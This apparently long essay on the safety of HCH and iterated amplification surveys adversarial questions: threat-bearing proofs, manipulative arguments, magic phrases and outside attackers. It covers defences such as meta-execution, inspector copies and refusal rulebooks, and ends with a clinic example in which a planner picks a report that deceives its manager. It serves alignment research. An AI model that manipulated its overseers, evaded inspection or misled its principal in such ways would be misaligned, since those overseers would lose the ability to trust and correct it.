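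This arrangement is a long chain, so Griffiths and Kalish's results are relevant, with the important difference that each copy adds a session of new thinking. The arrangement would work best if that thinking included checks against evidence as well as a fresh interpretation of the previous copy's notes. Kosoy also suggested sessions longer than two weeks if copies needed more time to learn the earlier results. Longer sessions mean fewer handovers for the same amount of work, and copies can rely on their own memory for more of that work.

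She proposed fixing the monoculture by including many people, perhaps a whole research community that communicates through a forum. In the spread model above, suppose half the copies come from a person who adopts the framing with probability 0.4 and half from a person who never adopts it from others. The average probability is then 0.2, and the eventual share of affected copies falls from 89% to about 3.5%. Steiner accepted that all the problems he had listed had fairly obvious solutions for simulations of actual people, but he thought they would be harder to solve in a model trained by iterated amplification.

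But in a mixed group, members with strong biases can have a disproportionate influence on the result. Navarro and colleagues also simulated chains in which people learned whether to follow a grammatical rule. Half the learners had a strong bias against the rule and on their own would have followed it about 9% of the time. The other half had a weak bias in its favour and would have followed it 67% of the time. The mixed chain settled at 27%, below the average of 38%, because learners with a weak bias adjusted to what they read and those with a strong bias barely did.

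Similarly, when half the jurors ignored everyone else's vote and leaned towards the defendant, their view largely decided the outcome. Stubborn people therefore help a mixed tree when they refuse to adopt a bad framing, but the tree is also likely to drift towards whatever they already believe.

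## A question that turns its reader against the task

A message that changed what a copy is trying to do would be more dangerous than one that spread a sad mood, because a sad copy still wants to help whoever asked the question. David Udell, who wrote about this problem in 2022 as a PhD student in philosophy, used the term "adversarial questions" for messages that make a normally cooperative copy stop answering in good faith. The term covers anything a copy reads while working that has this effect, including the output of a program.

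### A proof that ends in a threat

In Udell's main example, a copy has built a formal model of part of the world and wants to know whether it has any bad consequences. He runs an automated theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs. It returns a proof that unless he acts in a certain way, someone will simulate his life up to this moment many times and torture forever every simulation that also fails to act that way. He checks the proof line by line and cannot find a mistake.

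A valid proof only shows that its conclusion follows from its assumptions, and here the assumptions come from the copy's own model. He has good reason to suspect the model, but he may not be able to dismiss the threat. He is a simulation himself, so he can't assume that nobody could simulate him. Even if he thinks the threat has only a one-in-a-million chance of being real, endless punishment could seem more than a million times worse than one misleading answer. Udell expected him to give in unless he was extraordinarily brave.

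Suppose the root wants to know whether a new AI system is safe to switch on. Another copy has asked this one whether the design has any dangerous consequences, and the proof demands that he approve it. He could respond in several ways:

- He obeys, and replies that he found no dangerous consequences. The copy above would have to repeat the whole search to check this, so the root will probably hear that the design passed.
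- He reports everything, including the proof. This is honest, but the copy who reads it is the same person with the same fears, and is closer to the final answer.
- He replies that the search turned up something he would rather not pass on. The root can then learn that part of the work is missing, unless the copy above is curious enough to run the search again.
- He decides that his model must be wrong, throws the proof away and rebuilds the model. This costs time but leaves the copies above him unharmed.

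Asking again or taking a vote does little here, because each fresh copy may run the same search and read the same proof.

The person could prepare by resolving never to give in to threats. Every copy would share this resolution, and anyone who knew about it would have less reason to threaten them. But the resolution would have to hold when a copy believed the punishment was coming, and it is hard for anyone to know in advance whether their resolve would hold.

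### Ideologies, threats and unconstrained searches

Udell worried less about ideological arguments. Political writings, sound or not, have persuaded people to abandon their old goals and devote themselves to new ones, and parties and armies have formed around these texts. But Udell thought designers could manage the risk by choosing someone who is not easily swayed, having them work in a serious frame of mind, and warning them about arguments meant to change their values.

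These precautions might not help against a threat. A calm, intelligent person who expects a trick may still find no flaw in the proof. But Udell noted that nobody has yet come across a convincing threat of this kind. If such arguments exist, they must be rare in the areas people have already explored.

Udell's last and most general class covers anything else that might turn up in a search through possible texts or computations with no limits on what it can return. Human brains did not evolve to be secure, and people have read only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Udell found it plausible that some short string, even one that looked like nonsense, could change a reader's goals, much as flashing lights can trigger a seizure.

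Many such texts could exist without any copy being likely to read one by chance. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 280-character texts using only 26 letters and a space. If one in 10²⁰ of them would turn its reader against the task, there would be more than 10³⁸⁰ dangerous texts. But if a billion copies each read a thousand texts at random, the chance that any of them read a dangerous one would be about one in 100 million.

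Copies are therefore likely to meet such a text only if something selects texts for their effect on readers, or for a property correlated with that effect. Udell compared this to the difference between reading library books picked at random and reading books recommended by someone who wants to convert you.

### Three weaknesses that an attacker might use

Christiano had approached the same problem through computer security. He measures a system's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly. Security amplification aims to multiply this difficulty. If each round doubled an attacker's work, forty rounds would multiply it by about a trillion. The method also has to fix undiscovered weaknesses, because the attacker may be smarter than the defenders.

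Christiano proposed meta-execution, in which copies process an input in pieces so that no copy sees all of it. He considered how it might deal with three imagined weaknesses.

The simplest such question contains a magic phrase. Suppose the person goes wrong whenever they read the words "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, a different copy could read each word and answer questions about it. Other copies would use those answers to work out that the sentence is about someone who is not doing a certain activity, without ever seeing the three words together.

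An attacker might still get one copy to write the phrase in a message to another. Copies can make this harder by varying their wording at random. If a copy chose each of the three words from ten equally good alternatives, the phrase would appear one time in a thousand. Copies would then fail at random instead of all together, and majority votes can reduce random failures. Christiano accepted that this would not protect a person who went wrong on reading a phrase as common as "one more".

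The second weakness is vulnerability to unreasonably compelling arguments, which persuade people without giving them a good reason to believe the conclusion. Dividing up the sentences does not solve this, because someone eventually has to judge the argument. Christiano suggested that a copy judge it in outline, asking whether conclusion x follows from premises a and b without reading what the letters stand for. If the argument still seems convincing, the copy looks at the record of how it became convincing and asks whether those steps should have persuaded anyone. If one of the steps was misleading, other copies can break it down further.

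But an argument might convince people, and so might the record of how it convinced them, the record of checking that record, and so on without end. Further rounds of security amplification would never make such an argument harder to use. Christiano struggled to think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that survived all this checking should be called unreasonable.

He called the third weakness an appeal to a broken intuition. Some judgments are reactions that a person cannot break into steps, and a few of these may be badly wrong. In Christiano's example, which is close to Udell's, someone who considers a thought experiment about simulations and torture might panic and answer irrationally. Copies could ask the same question in many forms, look for reasons to distrust the reaction, and treat it as one piece of evidence among others. The copy who asked would then learn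 that people who consider a certain scenario come to believe that approving the design is extremely important, which is useful to know but does not settle whether to approve it.

This could help with Udell's threat if the frightened copy reported his reaction honestly. But a threat can work without misleading anyone. The copy might correctly believe that the punishment is coming and still give an answer that the person above him would not want. A check on his reasoning could find nothing wrong, because the problem is what he decides to do about a true belief.

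Christiano thought people could test some of this without advanced AI. Researchers could pick a simple idea and see whether a group that splits its work into pieces can make decisions without any member encountering that idea, even when someone has designed the inputs to expose them to it. He later added that meta-execution could not work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

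### Does there have to be an attacker?

Steiner's point that adversarial examples may never come up unless someone looks for them was also a direct objection to Udell's argument. Udell largely agreed. He said he had been thinking of inputs like the flashing lights and their text equivalents, and that such inputs would matter less as long as the tree did not create its own adversaries.

That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. The theorem prover in his example isn't designed to harm anyone, but a program that searches for alarming consequences is well suited to finding alarming texts.

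Udell also argued from history that people have produced few texts that turn their readers in this way, so such texts should rarely appear in a tree that sticks to human thinking. Humanity has done far more thinking than the tree of 1.1 billion one-day sessions would, so history seems a reasonable guide for a tree of that size. It is a weaker guide to a much larger tree, or to one that pursues a single strange subject further than anyone has before.

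Wei Dai, a researcher who has written many critiques of Christiano's approach, replied that the adversary could be outside the tree. A competitor with its own AI system could run the kind of search that the designers of HCH had forbidden, looking for a message that seems harmless but leads some part of the tree to produce an adversarial question.

For example, a competitor might publish a set of measurements with an odd pattern. The root asks what explains the pattern, and copies lower down try out formulas. The formula that fits best leads to a further calculation whose result spells out a threat. An inspector who read the measurements at the start would have found nothing wrong, because the threat could not be read until the copies worked it out.

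An attacker who could predict how the person thinks could prepare all this without access to the tree. There is some evidence that inputs developed on machines can work on people. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) reported that adversarial images made for image models also affect the human brain, and said that one of his greatest fears was AI that could manipulate particular people. This suggests that an attacker might not have to experiment on the person directly, although an image that affects what someone sees is a long way from a message that makes them betray a task they care about.

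One successful attack could be enough to corrupt many copies. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders (2018) listed misleading philosophical arguments, blackmail and adversarial examples for humans among the possible attacks. He pointed out that the first corrupted copy could try to pass the attack on to others, whether it came across the attack by chance or someone planted it.

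Udell replied to Dai that he had pictured a world in which AI-assisted attackers could not yet reach HCH, and that he had not expected the tree to withstand them. This narrows his claim considerably. It might cover a tree that uses a fixed library to answer questions its designers wrote, but it would not cover one that reads the open internet or has to evaluate a competitor's offer.

In an earlier exchange, Dai had asked Christiano how anyone could secure a system against an attacker even slightly smarter than its defenders. A mathematical proof of security would need an exact definition of what the attacker can do. Testing finds only the weaknesses that testers are able to look for, and it relies on a human judge to recognise a failure. Christiano aimed only for a system that resisted attackers no smarter than the best AI that could be built with the available computing power. He thought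 that a sufficiently powerful attacker could always defeat a system, if only by breaking its physical security.

### What the remedies cost

Choosing the person carefully takes little effort and should help most against ideological arguments. But designers cannot test a candidate on texts that nobody has found, and every copy will share any weakness the tests miss. One commenter, like Kosoy, imagined a group of researchers instead of a single person, and Udell agreed that a group with its own rules might be harder to turn against the task.

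Another remedy, which Udell took from Christiano, is to have additional copies read the transcripts of other copies' work and remove anyone who has stopped cooperating. This roughly doubles the work of running the tree and exposes the inspectors to whatever the first copy read. Suppose an adversarial question turns 30% of its readers, independently, and an inspector who has not been turned always notices a copy who has. Then a bad answer gets past inspection only 9% of the time. If the question turns 90% of its readers, the figure is 81%, and if it turns everyone, inspection achieves nothing. Inspectors could read the transcript in pieces to reduce the danger, but they might then miss what was wrong with it.

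They would also need to distinguish a copy who has been manipulated from one who has changed their mind for good reasons. Dai raised a similar difficulty about automated filters. Suppose someone writes a series of messages designed to make the reader pass an idea on to his friends, and words them so that a filter is unlikely to flag them. Dai asked how the filter would distinguish these messages from an ordinary conversation about what is moral.

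Udell also mentioned debate as a way to screen questions before a copy reads them. Two AI systems would argue before a human judge about whether a question was too manipulative to show to anyone. But a commenter pointed out that a debater wins by convincing the judge, by whatever means work. The screening could therefore expose the judge to the same kind of manipulation.

By Udell's account, Christiano expected such safeguards to keep up as the tree grew, because a mechanism built to catch adversarial questions should use computing power more efficiently than the accidents that produce them. This is a good argument about accidents, but it doesn't cover an outside attacker, who also works deliberately.

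Udell's broadest remedy is a rulebook that would tell the person never to run an unconstrained search, and to reply "I cannot safely explore this" when a question leads somewhere dangerous. He argued that designers could rule out large areas at once, so they would not have to foresee every danger. A rule against dangerous searches also applies before the search starts, when the copy has not yet read a convincing threat that would give them an overwhelming reason to break the rules.

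It is hard to draw a line between safe and unsafe programs. A program that checks whether one bridge design can carry a given load is safe enough, but one that looks for anything bad that follows from a model of the world may not be. A lot of useful research falls between the two.

In Udell's notation, ordinary HCH gives every question in a set Q an answer from a set A. In the restricted version, answers come from a larger set A*, which contains everything in A plus the refusal. A refusal is safer than a false answer because the copy above can see that something is missing. But even rare refusals could leave most large answers incomplete. If each sub-question independently had a 1% chance of being refused, an answer that depended on 100 sub-questions would be complete only 37% of the time, and one that depended on 1,000 about once in 23,000 attempts. An attacker who could not turn a copy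 against its task might still make it refuse, by working political material into a question that the tree needed to answer.

All of these measures, along with the limits on message length that Udell also proposed, make the tree slower or less capable. He recognised that this could reduce safety, because a careful team that relies on staying ahead of its competitors may lose its lead if its system is slower.

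Dai thought Udell had still understated the drawbacks. One of Udell's suggested rules would have copies refuse all political questions. Dai asked whether people would then have to give up hope that HCH could help moral and social progress keep pace with technological progress. Udell said they probably would. He thought people reason so badly about politics that a first AI research assistant should stick to the kinds of research people are good at and help design a better system that could deal with politics later. That plan works only if political questions can wait, and at least one of them, who should control the better system, would need an answer before it was built.

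Udell had also suggested refusing questions about decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, including how to respond to threats and to people who can predict what you will do. But the tree's users may not get to choose when such questions come up. If a hostile power makes a threat, or a possible partner offers a deal, they have to respond somehow, and Dai asked whether they would have to do so without their most capable adviser. Losing help with decision theory worried Udell more than losing political advice, because he thought that solving the rest of the alignment problem might require a lot of it. He hoped that copies could make progress while avoiding its most dangerous areas, as careful human researchers had done. But he called this answer inadequate, and said that working out how HCH should handle decision theory would be a separate project.

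## A tree whose members see only short messages

Udell's rulebook protects copies by keeping them away from certain subjects, while Christiano's approach limits how much any one copy can read, whatever the subject. A short enough message can't contain an elaborate threat, and if there are few enough possible messages, people could check all of them in advance. But the copies lose any skill that requires seeing a problem as a whole.

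Saunders calls this arrangement low-bandwidth oversight. In the high-bandwidth version, a copy has between fifteen minutes and a day and can read as much as they have time for. A low-bandwidth copy can read only messages from a fixed, finite set, whether in the question they receive or in other copies' answers. Anything longer arrives as a label, which the copy can pass on without seeing the text it stands for.

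### One sentence, taken apart

Meta-execution is Christiano's procedure for working this way. Suppose someone gives the tree the sentence "The bank refused the loan because it was risky" and asks what was risky. Anyone who reads the sentence knows the answer is the loan. Here is one way the copies could find that answer without any of them reading the sentence. Capital letters are labels.

1. The first copy reads "According to S, what was risky?", where S is a label for the sentence. They ask for the meaning of S.
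2. A simple program splits S at the spaces, and a different copy opens each word. The copy who opens "bank" returns two meanings, a company that lends money and the edge of a river, each with a list of properties. The copy who opens "refused" replies that this takes somebody who can make decisions and something for them to turn down.
3. Other copies use these replies to work out the grammar, and find the pattern "A did B to C because D was E".
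4. A copy asks which meaning of A could do B. Copies who check the lists of properties reply that a company can make decisions and a riverbank cannot.
5. D is the word "it", which could refer to A or C. A copy asks, "If a lender turns something down because of a risk, is the risky thing more likely to be the lender or what it turned down?" The answer is what it turned down.
6. The first copy receives the label C and returns it, and the program replaces the label with "the loan".

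The copy who answers the question in step 5 reads something close to the original sentence, but in words that another copy chose. Christiano's hope depends on this difference. The outside input and the other copies both shape what a copy reads, and the other copies try to pass on only messages that their readers can handle safely. An attacker controls the input but also has to overcome their efforts.

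The job takes longer when nobody in the tree knows the words. *Amplification Discussion Notes* is Saunders's summary of a 2018 online conversation with Christiano, Dai and Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought. Stuhlmüller asked how copies would handle the command "Gyre a farbled bleg" if they had never learned those words but had data that could teach them. Christiano suggested starting with "What's the meaning of the command?" and then asking about the meaning of each word, any idioms and the grammar.

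The answers would be large trees of meaning. The one for "gyre" would cover what sort of thing gyres, what it gyres, when people say it has happened, and why someone might ask for it. Copies would build the tree by looking up definitions, or by proposing a definition and checking it against examples of how people use the word. Most of the tree would be irrelevant to the command. A sentence that one person understands in two seconds could therefore take hundreds of sessions.

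### Measuring how hard an attack is to find

To argue that splitting questions makes the tree safer, Christiano needed a measure of how complex a question is. He imagined a person drawing questions at random by any method that isn't deliberately malicious. They might type random letters, or think of an event in their life and ask about it. Half the time, they would draw a question in one of these ways, imagine the work of answering it, and pick one of the sub-questions that came up. If µ(Q) is the chance that the whole process produces the question Q, then the complexity of Q is

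k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and each additional bit of complexity means half the probability. Complexity differs from length, because an everyday question can be more likely, and therefore less complex, than a shorter string of random letters.

The measure also covers an attacker who can choose from many questions. Suppose 1,024 questions, each with a complexity of 50 bits, would turn a copy against the task. An attacker who picks one at random needs only 40 bits of selection, because a person drawing questions innocently would hit one of the 1,024 after about 2⁴⁰ draws.

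Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest question that can corrupt a single copy, and let k⁰ be the complexity at which questions become too simple to split. Christiano's argument works only if k⁰ is lower than kᴬ and every question above k⁰ can be split into strictly simpler pieces. The copies can then keep splitting a question until every piece is below kᴬ and so too simple to be an attack. A question that would have corrupted one copy no longer corrupts the group, so an attacker needs a more complex one.

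The next round builds a group out of such groups and raises the standard again. Early rounds do not have to be extremely thorough. A group might split a thousand-word message into sentences and leave the groups inside it to split the sentences into words.

Limiting message length partly answers Dai's worry about attackers who are smarter than the defenders. If no message shorter than 27 bits can corrupt a copy, even a genius cannot write one that does. The attacker would have to exploit the way the copies split questions and combine answers. The argument also assumes that copies who are each cooperative will cooperate as a group, which does not necessarily follow.

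### How much a sub-question has to leave out

A sub-question is not always simpler than its parent, the question it came from, which Christiano called the superquery. He gave the example of "When did X happen?", where X is a label. Someone might ask this while working out whether X helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Because so many parents lead to this question, a person drawing questions at random is fairly likely to produce it.

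Suppose that answering any question produces N sub-questions, and that the parents Q₁, Q₂ and so on could all lead to the sub-question Q′. Half of all draws produce a sub-question, and each of a parent's N sub-questions is equally likely, so

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

For Q′ to be simpler than its actual parent Q, µ(Q′) must be greater than µ(Q). The formula guarantees this if Q accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all possible parents. With 16 sub-questions, that is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so somebody who reads only the sub-question must have less than one chance in 32 of guessing its parent. Each sub-question therefore has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the parent.

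For example, suppose a question has a complexity of 40 bits and is one of 64 equally likely parents of the same sub-question. The parents' total probability is 2⁻³⁴, and dividing by 32 gives 2⁻³⁹, so the sub-question has a complexity of at most 39 bits, one less than its parent. With only 16 parents, the upper bound would be 41 bits, which wouldn't guarantee that the sub-question is simpler than its parent.

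Many useful sub-questions reveal the question they came from. A copy asked "Why did Mr Hargreaves move the blue ladder on 9 March?" learns a good deal about the larger investigation. Replacing details with labels helps, since "Why did P move Q on date R?" could belong to thousands of investigations, but at some point the copies have to use the facts about Mr Hargreaves. An attacker would look for a danger that labels can't hide because every useful sub-question has to mention it.

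Christiano was sure this definition of complexity was not the right one and expected that researchers could improve on it. He thought a better account would need a way of splitting questions in which any small group of sub-questions could have come from a much larger group of parent questions.

An argument that remains convincing at every level of checking is a more basic obstacle. If such an argument exists with a complexity of, say, 50 bits, no number of rounds can raise the complexity of the simplest attack above 50 bits.

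### How many messages people could test

The scheme depends on the simplest questions being safe. Christiano thought people could test this directly, using a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist who knew about every danger anyone had thought of. A tester who produced a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 in a year, and ten testers would produce 2 million. He suspected that testers who deliberately looked for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random draws, so a year's work by ten people could be equivalent to testing between 20 million and 2 billion random questions.

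He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He did not know where between those numbers attacks would begin to appear. The table converts these figures to bits and shows how long going through that many messages would take at 200,000 a year. The middle row illustrates a limit of six common words.

| Number of possible messages | Bits | Person-years to test them all |
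|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 27 | 500 |
| 10¹⁸ (six words, each from a list of 1,000) | 60 | 5 trillion |
| 10³⁰ | 100 | 5 × 10²⁴ |

The middle row assumes that each word is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. Ordinary six-word sentences are much more predictable and so have fewer bits, but an attacker doesn't have to write ordinary sentences. Even a six-word limit, which would make most conversations impossible, allows far more messages than anyone could test.

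Saunders worked out what the two ends of Christiano's range would mean. With 10⁸ possible messages, a copy could read about ten words of typical English, two arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or six pixels of a greyscale picture. With 10³⁰, it could read about 38 words of typical English, seven arbitrary words, or 24 pixels. Designers would therefore do better to limit messages by how common they are rather than how long, since ten everyday words use no more of the allowance than two arbitrary ones.

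Random testing can also miss rare attacks. If an attack comes up once in 100 million draws on average, a test of 100 million draws has a 37% chance of missing it. Testing every allowed message would avoid this, and the 500 person-years needed are within reach of a large project. But a tester may not report a message that has just turned them against the project, so other people would need to watch the testers.

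### Skills that do not come apart

Dai used translation to show what the copies would lose. Suppose a person has learned to translate well by reading thousands of English sentences alongside their French translations. They cannot write down how they do it, and can only use the skill by reading a sentence and seeing what comes to mind. The English "you" becomes "tu" or "vous" depending on how well the writer knows the reader. Copies who each saw one word of a letter could ask how well the writer knows the reader, but they would miss all the other clues that a translator responds to without being able to name.

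Christiano proposed to split such tasks anyway and accept the loss. The translations would get worse with each round, until the copies knew no French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. He called a person limited in this way an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common questions, or about 30 bits. (An overseer, in his writing, is the person whose judgement guides the system.)

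He cared whether enough of these restricted copies, working together, could still reach any level of capability, or whether they would get stuck. He accepted that they would never solve some problems that a single unrestricted person can. But they could make up for lost skills by learning from dictionaries, texts and human experts. The tree's records would then contain a knowledge of French, for example, even though no single copy knew the language.

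This brings outside material back into the tree, along with its dangers. In *Amplification Discussion Notes*, Christiano says that if a task can only be learned from a particular source of data, the tree has to use that source, and that some sources will be inherently unsafe. He later came to think that meta-execution cannot work on its own, which means the tree also needs some other protection.

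Christiano had some evidence that splitting can go further than people expect. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about a picture that a judge cannot see. One debater might say the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and defend this with a simpler claim, such as that two lines meet at about 60 degrees. If the debaters end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. Christiano thought an honest debater could win quite easily. He concluded that copies could follow the same steps in reverse, from pixels to lines to ears, and recognise the cat.

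A commenter replied that this works only when the judge understands what distinguishes the possible answers. People can reliably tell two similar faces apart without knowing which features they are using, so they wouldn't know which simpler claims to ask about. Three rounds of an informal game are not much evidence either way, but telling similar faces apart is the kind of task on which to test the method.

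Creative work raises a similar problem, because a person may solve a design problem through a sudden insight that nobody can divide into steps. In the 2018 conversation, Saunders split such tasks into proposing solutions and evaluating them. Restricted copies could generate a huge number of proposals and check each one, but a search on that scale might find a proposal that fools the people checking it. Christiano thought that imitating how humans come up with ideas would make this much less likely but still possible, so the tree would still need a secure way to evaluate proposals. Restricting copies to protect them from dangerous texts could therefore push the tree towards the wide searches that Udell wanted to forbid.

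The copies would also have to use concepts that none of them fully grasped. Christiano suggested that they search for a concept with the properties they need and then check what else it would lead them to believe. In mathematics, they might look for a notion of "elegant" that picks out promising lines of proof, then check that calling a proof elegant did not lead them to other conclusions they would object to. Stuhlmüller asked what would happen if the copies also lacked the concepts of "proof" and "inquiry", and Christiano had no general answer. Stuhlmüller pointed out that examples of this problem are hard to discuss because any example uses concepts that people already know.

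### Whose judgement is left

The case for trusting HCH starts from the idea that every copy is a careful and decent person, but it is less clear how much those qualities help when each copy reads only ten words at a time.

Saunders pointed out that if the set of messages is finite, designers could record the person's response to each one and replace the person with a table of those responses. Anyone who doubts that a tree could do a task by consulting a table of 100 million fixed responses, however many times, should also doubt that a tree of restricted copies could do it.

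He compared two ways of building the tree. In one, a well-meaning person called Bob answers each question as he sees fit, and people trust the tree because Bob means well and reasons as humans do. In the other, a team of safety researchers led by Alice writes the table, which specifies the sub-questions to ask in each case and how to combine the answers. People would trust this tree because they thought Alice's team understood how to divide up tasks safely. If Alice's team gives Bob a detailed manual, he works more like the table than like someone answering as he sees fit. He can still understand a message with a spelling mistake, but there is little else for him to notice in ten words.

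One reader objected that this brings back the problem HCH was meant to avoid, because Alice's team has to find and solve every critical problem of reasoning before anyone uses the system. Saunders partly agreed. The team could make the table more robust by adding misspelled versions of questions, or a thousand extra checks for signs of trouble. But the team would still need a process that could correct anything that might go wrong in the reasoning.

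Dai thought the willingness to help might itself resemble translation. When he tried to describe how he would serve somebody well, he listed building a picture of the person, using it to understand what they meant, and balancing their request against their values and their need to stay in control. He could not say exactly how he did any of these things. If copies can use this knowledge only when they see a whole request in context, they cannot use it once the request is split. They would then take ambiguous requests too literally without noticing the ambiguity.

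Learning these skills from people outside the tree might not help. If the tree showed an outside expert large pieces of its work, it might expose the expert to an attack and then learn from their corrupted judgement. Showing only small pieces would lose the same information as before. Dai saw no safe way for the system to learn to be corrigible.

Christiano replied that he was asking for less than Dai supposed. Dai had imagined an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, not knowing that its user would disapprove. Christiano counted this as incompetence, and said the AI would be incorrigible only if it hid the theft because it knew the user would object. He did not expect a small set of simple questions to contain much skill at understanding people, but he hoped that the copies could, from the start, avoid working against the user, and that the tree would understand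 the user better as it grew. Dai accepted that he had misread Christiano's use of "incorrigible", but pointed out that until the tree improved, it would have to either turn down everything except literal-minded tasks or make mistakes like the bank robbery quite often.

Christiano's reply shows that a restricted copy could remain honest and cooperative, which doesn't require fully understanding what somebody wants. But much of a person's decency lies in how they respond to a whole situation. An adviser who reads a client's entire letter about a loan may notice that the client is frightened and suggest waiting a week. A copy who sees only the question "Does clause P charge a fee?" can't notice the fear. The tree can consider the client's feelings only if someone has written a rule that tells a copy to ask about them. So a restricted tree gets most of its values from its designers' instructions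 and from whatever it learns outside, and far fewer from the character of the person inside it.

Saunders said this made him more nervous about Christiano's approach. He warned people not to add Christiano's confidence to the comfort they took from picturing sensible people helping one another, because Christiano thought the restricted version was the most likely to work.

Christiano hoped that researchers could find a small core of simple questions from which any amount of sophisticated reasoning could grow. If iterated amplification worked well, he thought its core was about equally likely to be one that people understood explicitly or a messy one learned from humans. An explicit core would make the system much easier to check.

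Unaided people may not be clever enough to find such a core. A participant in the discussion of Saunders's post suggested having an unrestricted tree design the core, which a restricted tree would then use. The unrestricted tree would need to solve only this one problem, so it could be smaller and would face fewer dangerous inputs. A tree of 10¹⁵ copies might be safe and large enough for the job even if one of 10²⁰ would almost certainly go wrong. But another participant pointed out that a corrupted unrestricted tree could hide the message that corrupted it in its design for the core, where the people checking the design would read it.

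## A harmful program carried out by well-meaning copies

Copies who read only a few words at a time are harder to attack, but together they can carry out a plan without any of them knowing what it is. A malign subcomputation is a goal-directed process run by many copies, none of whom holds its goal. It can happen even if no copy lapses or gives in to a threat. It also differs from something like Steiner's sad text, which spreads but has no goal.

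Christiano discussed this danger fairly abstractly. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised his work, wrote that he would benefit from a more concrete example of how harmful optimisation could run "on top of" the copies. An invented case about a small clinic may help.

### A planner that no copy can see

The clinic receives eight complaints a month, and its manager asks the tree how to reduce them. One copy hands the question to a planning program. For each possible report to the manager, the program predicts what she would do after reading it and how many complaints the clinic would then receive. It returns the report with the fewest predicted complaints.

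Suppose it considers four reports:

- "Retrain the reception staff." The manager would agree, and complaints would fall to seven.
- "Answer the telephone faster." She would agree, and complaints would fall to five.
- "Remove the complaints address from the website." She would refuse, and complaints would stay at eight.
- "Simplify the contact page." This also removes the address, but the report doesn't mention it. She would agree, and complaints would fall to one.

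The copies run the program by hand. Each receives a state (the lowest number so far) and one new symbol, then looks up the reply in a list of rules.

| State received | Symbol read | State returned | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 7 | Retraining becomes the best report so far |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | The telephone report replaces it |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | The honest report about the address loses |
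| 5 | 1 | 1 | The misleading report wins |

The last copy followed the rule "in state 5, with symbol 1, change to state 1". That step selected a report that deceives the manager, although nobody in the tree wanted to mislead her. The last copy saw only two digits, and other copies had worked out the predictions behind the four numbers through thousands of similar steps.

A Turing machine is a device that reads a symbol, follows a rule, writes a symbol and moves on. With enough time and storage, it can run any program. Strong HCH can imitate a Turing machine with the help of labels, and weak HCH can do so with questions alone. For example, a copy might receive the question "What is in cell 40 after step 1,000?" The answer depends only on what was in cells 39, 40 and 41 after step 999, so the copy asks three other copies about those cells and applies the rule.

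*Weak HCH accesses EXP* gives a proof that weak HCH can solve every problem in EXP, the class of yes-or-no problems a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with the length of the question. In the proof, the tree runs a program that stops within that time.

Running a program by having each copy ask three questions is extremely inefficient. Twenty steps would take about 5.2 billion sessions, and the tree has only 1.1 billion. A chain of copies is much more efficient. If each copy applied a rule every two seconds for eight hours, 1.1 billion copies would complete about 16 trillion steps, but a processor that does a billion steps a second could do the same in only four or five hours. A sophisticated planner would therefore need either a vast tree or a copy with access to a computer, like the one who ran the theorem prover in Udell's example.

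A copy who understood the clinic's planner would not start it, so it would have to get into the tree some other way.

### Searching for a program that works

One way well-meaning copies could come to run a harmful program is by trial and error. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano describes a computation that tries simple programs until one gives the right answers in past cases, then runs that program on new cases. Machine learning works roughly like this, and it is a sensible approach when nobody knows how to solve a problem directly.

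Suppose the copies test programs on 20 past decisions by the clinic, each with two options, and accept only a program that picks the better option every time. A program that guesses would pass only about once in a million attempts. But if hiding the complaints address was never an option in those 20 cases, a program that makes patients happier and one that only reduces recorded complaints would both pass.

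Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem in an exchange with Christiano published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It is fairly easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals.

Yudkowsky thought that an exact imitation of a human would avoid the problem, because its answers would have only the properties of the human's answers. HCH starts with this advantage because it is made of exact copies, but it loses the advantage if the copies choose programs by testing them and then run the winner without understanding it.

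### Selection among 10¹⁰⁰ copies

A harmful process could also develop from the messages themselves, because copies pass some on more readily than others. Christiano worried that in a large enough group, this selection could produce patterns that act like powerful agents with their own goals. He thought selection among 10¹⁰⁰ people should be much stronger than the evolution that produced humans.

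A tree in which each copy asks ten questions has 10¹⁰⁰ copies at its hundredth level. If every copy passes upward the answer they find most convincing, the root receives the most convincing of 10¹⁰⁰ answers. This is about 332 bits of selection on the scale Christiano used for attacks, and he felt fairly unsafe at 100 bits. The tree of 1.1 billion sessions would apply only about 30 bits, close to the 27 he felt fairly safe with.

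These figures overstate the danger somewhat. The copies are trying to pick true answers, and true answers are usually more convincing than false ones. Copies who think alike will also produce many near-duplicate answers, which leaves fewer to select from. But if false answers can be made more convincing than true ones, a search on this scale is more likely to find them.

Selection also needs time to improve a pattern, and a hundred levels is short compared with the history of life. If a pattern spreads 10% more successfully than its rival at each level, the ratio between them grows about 14,000-fold over a hundred levels, but only 2.6-fold over ten. But people can improve a message deliberately, which evolution cannot do, and the long chains that Kosoy proposed would have many more handovers.

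### Two innocent questions

In Christiano's third route, a copy asks, "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. The copy then asks, "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Christiano pointed out that these innocuous steps could produce incorrigible behaviour by accident. This route requires neither a search for programs nor a message that spreads.

In the clinic, the answer to the copy's first question might be "fewer complaints, shorter waits and lower costs". The list leaves out honesty towards the manager, because people rarely think to include it when asked what a manager wants for a clinic. Other copies then propose plans and score them against the list. If the copy who picks the winner sees only the scores, the misleading report wins again, this time without anyone running a strange program.

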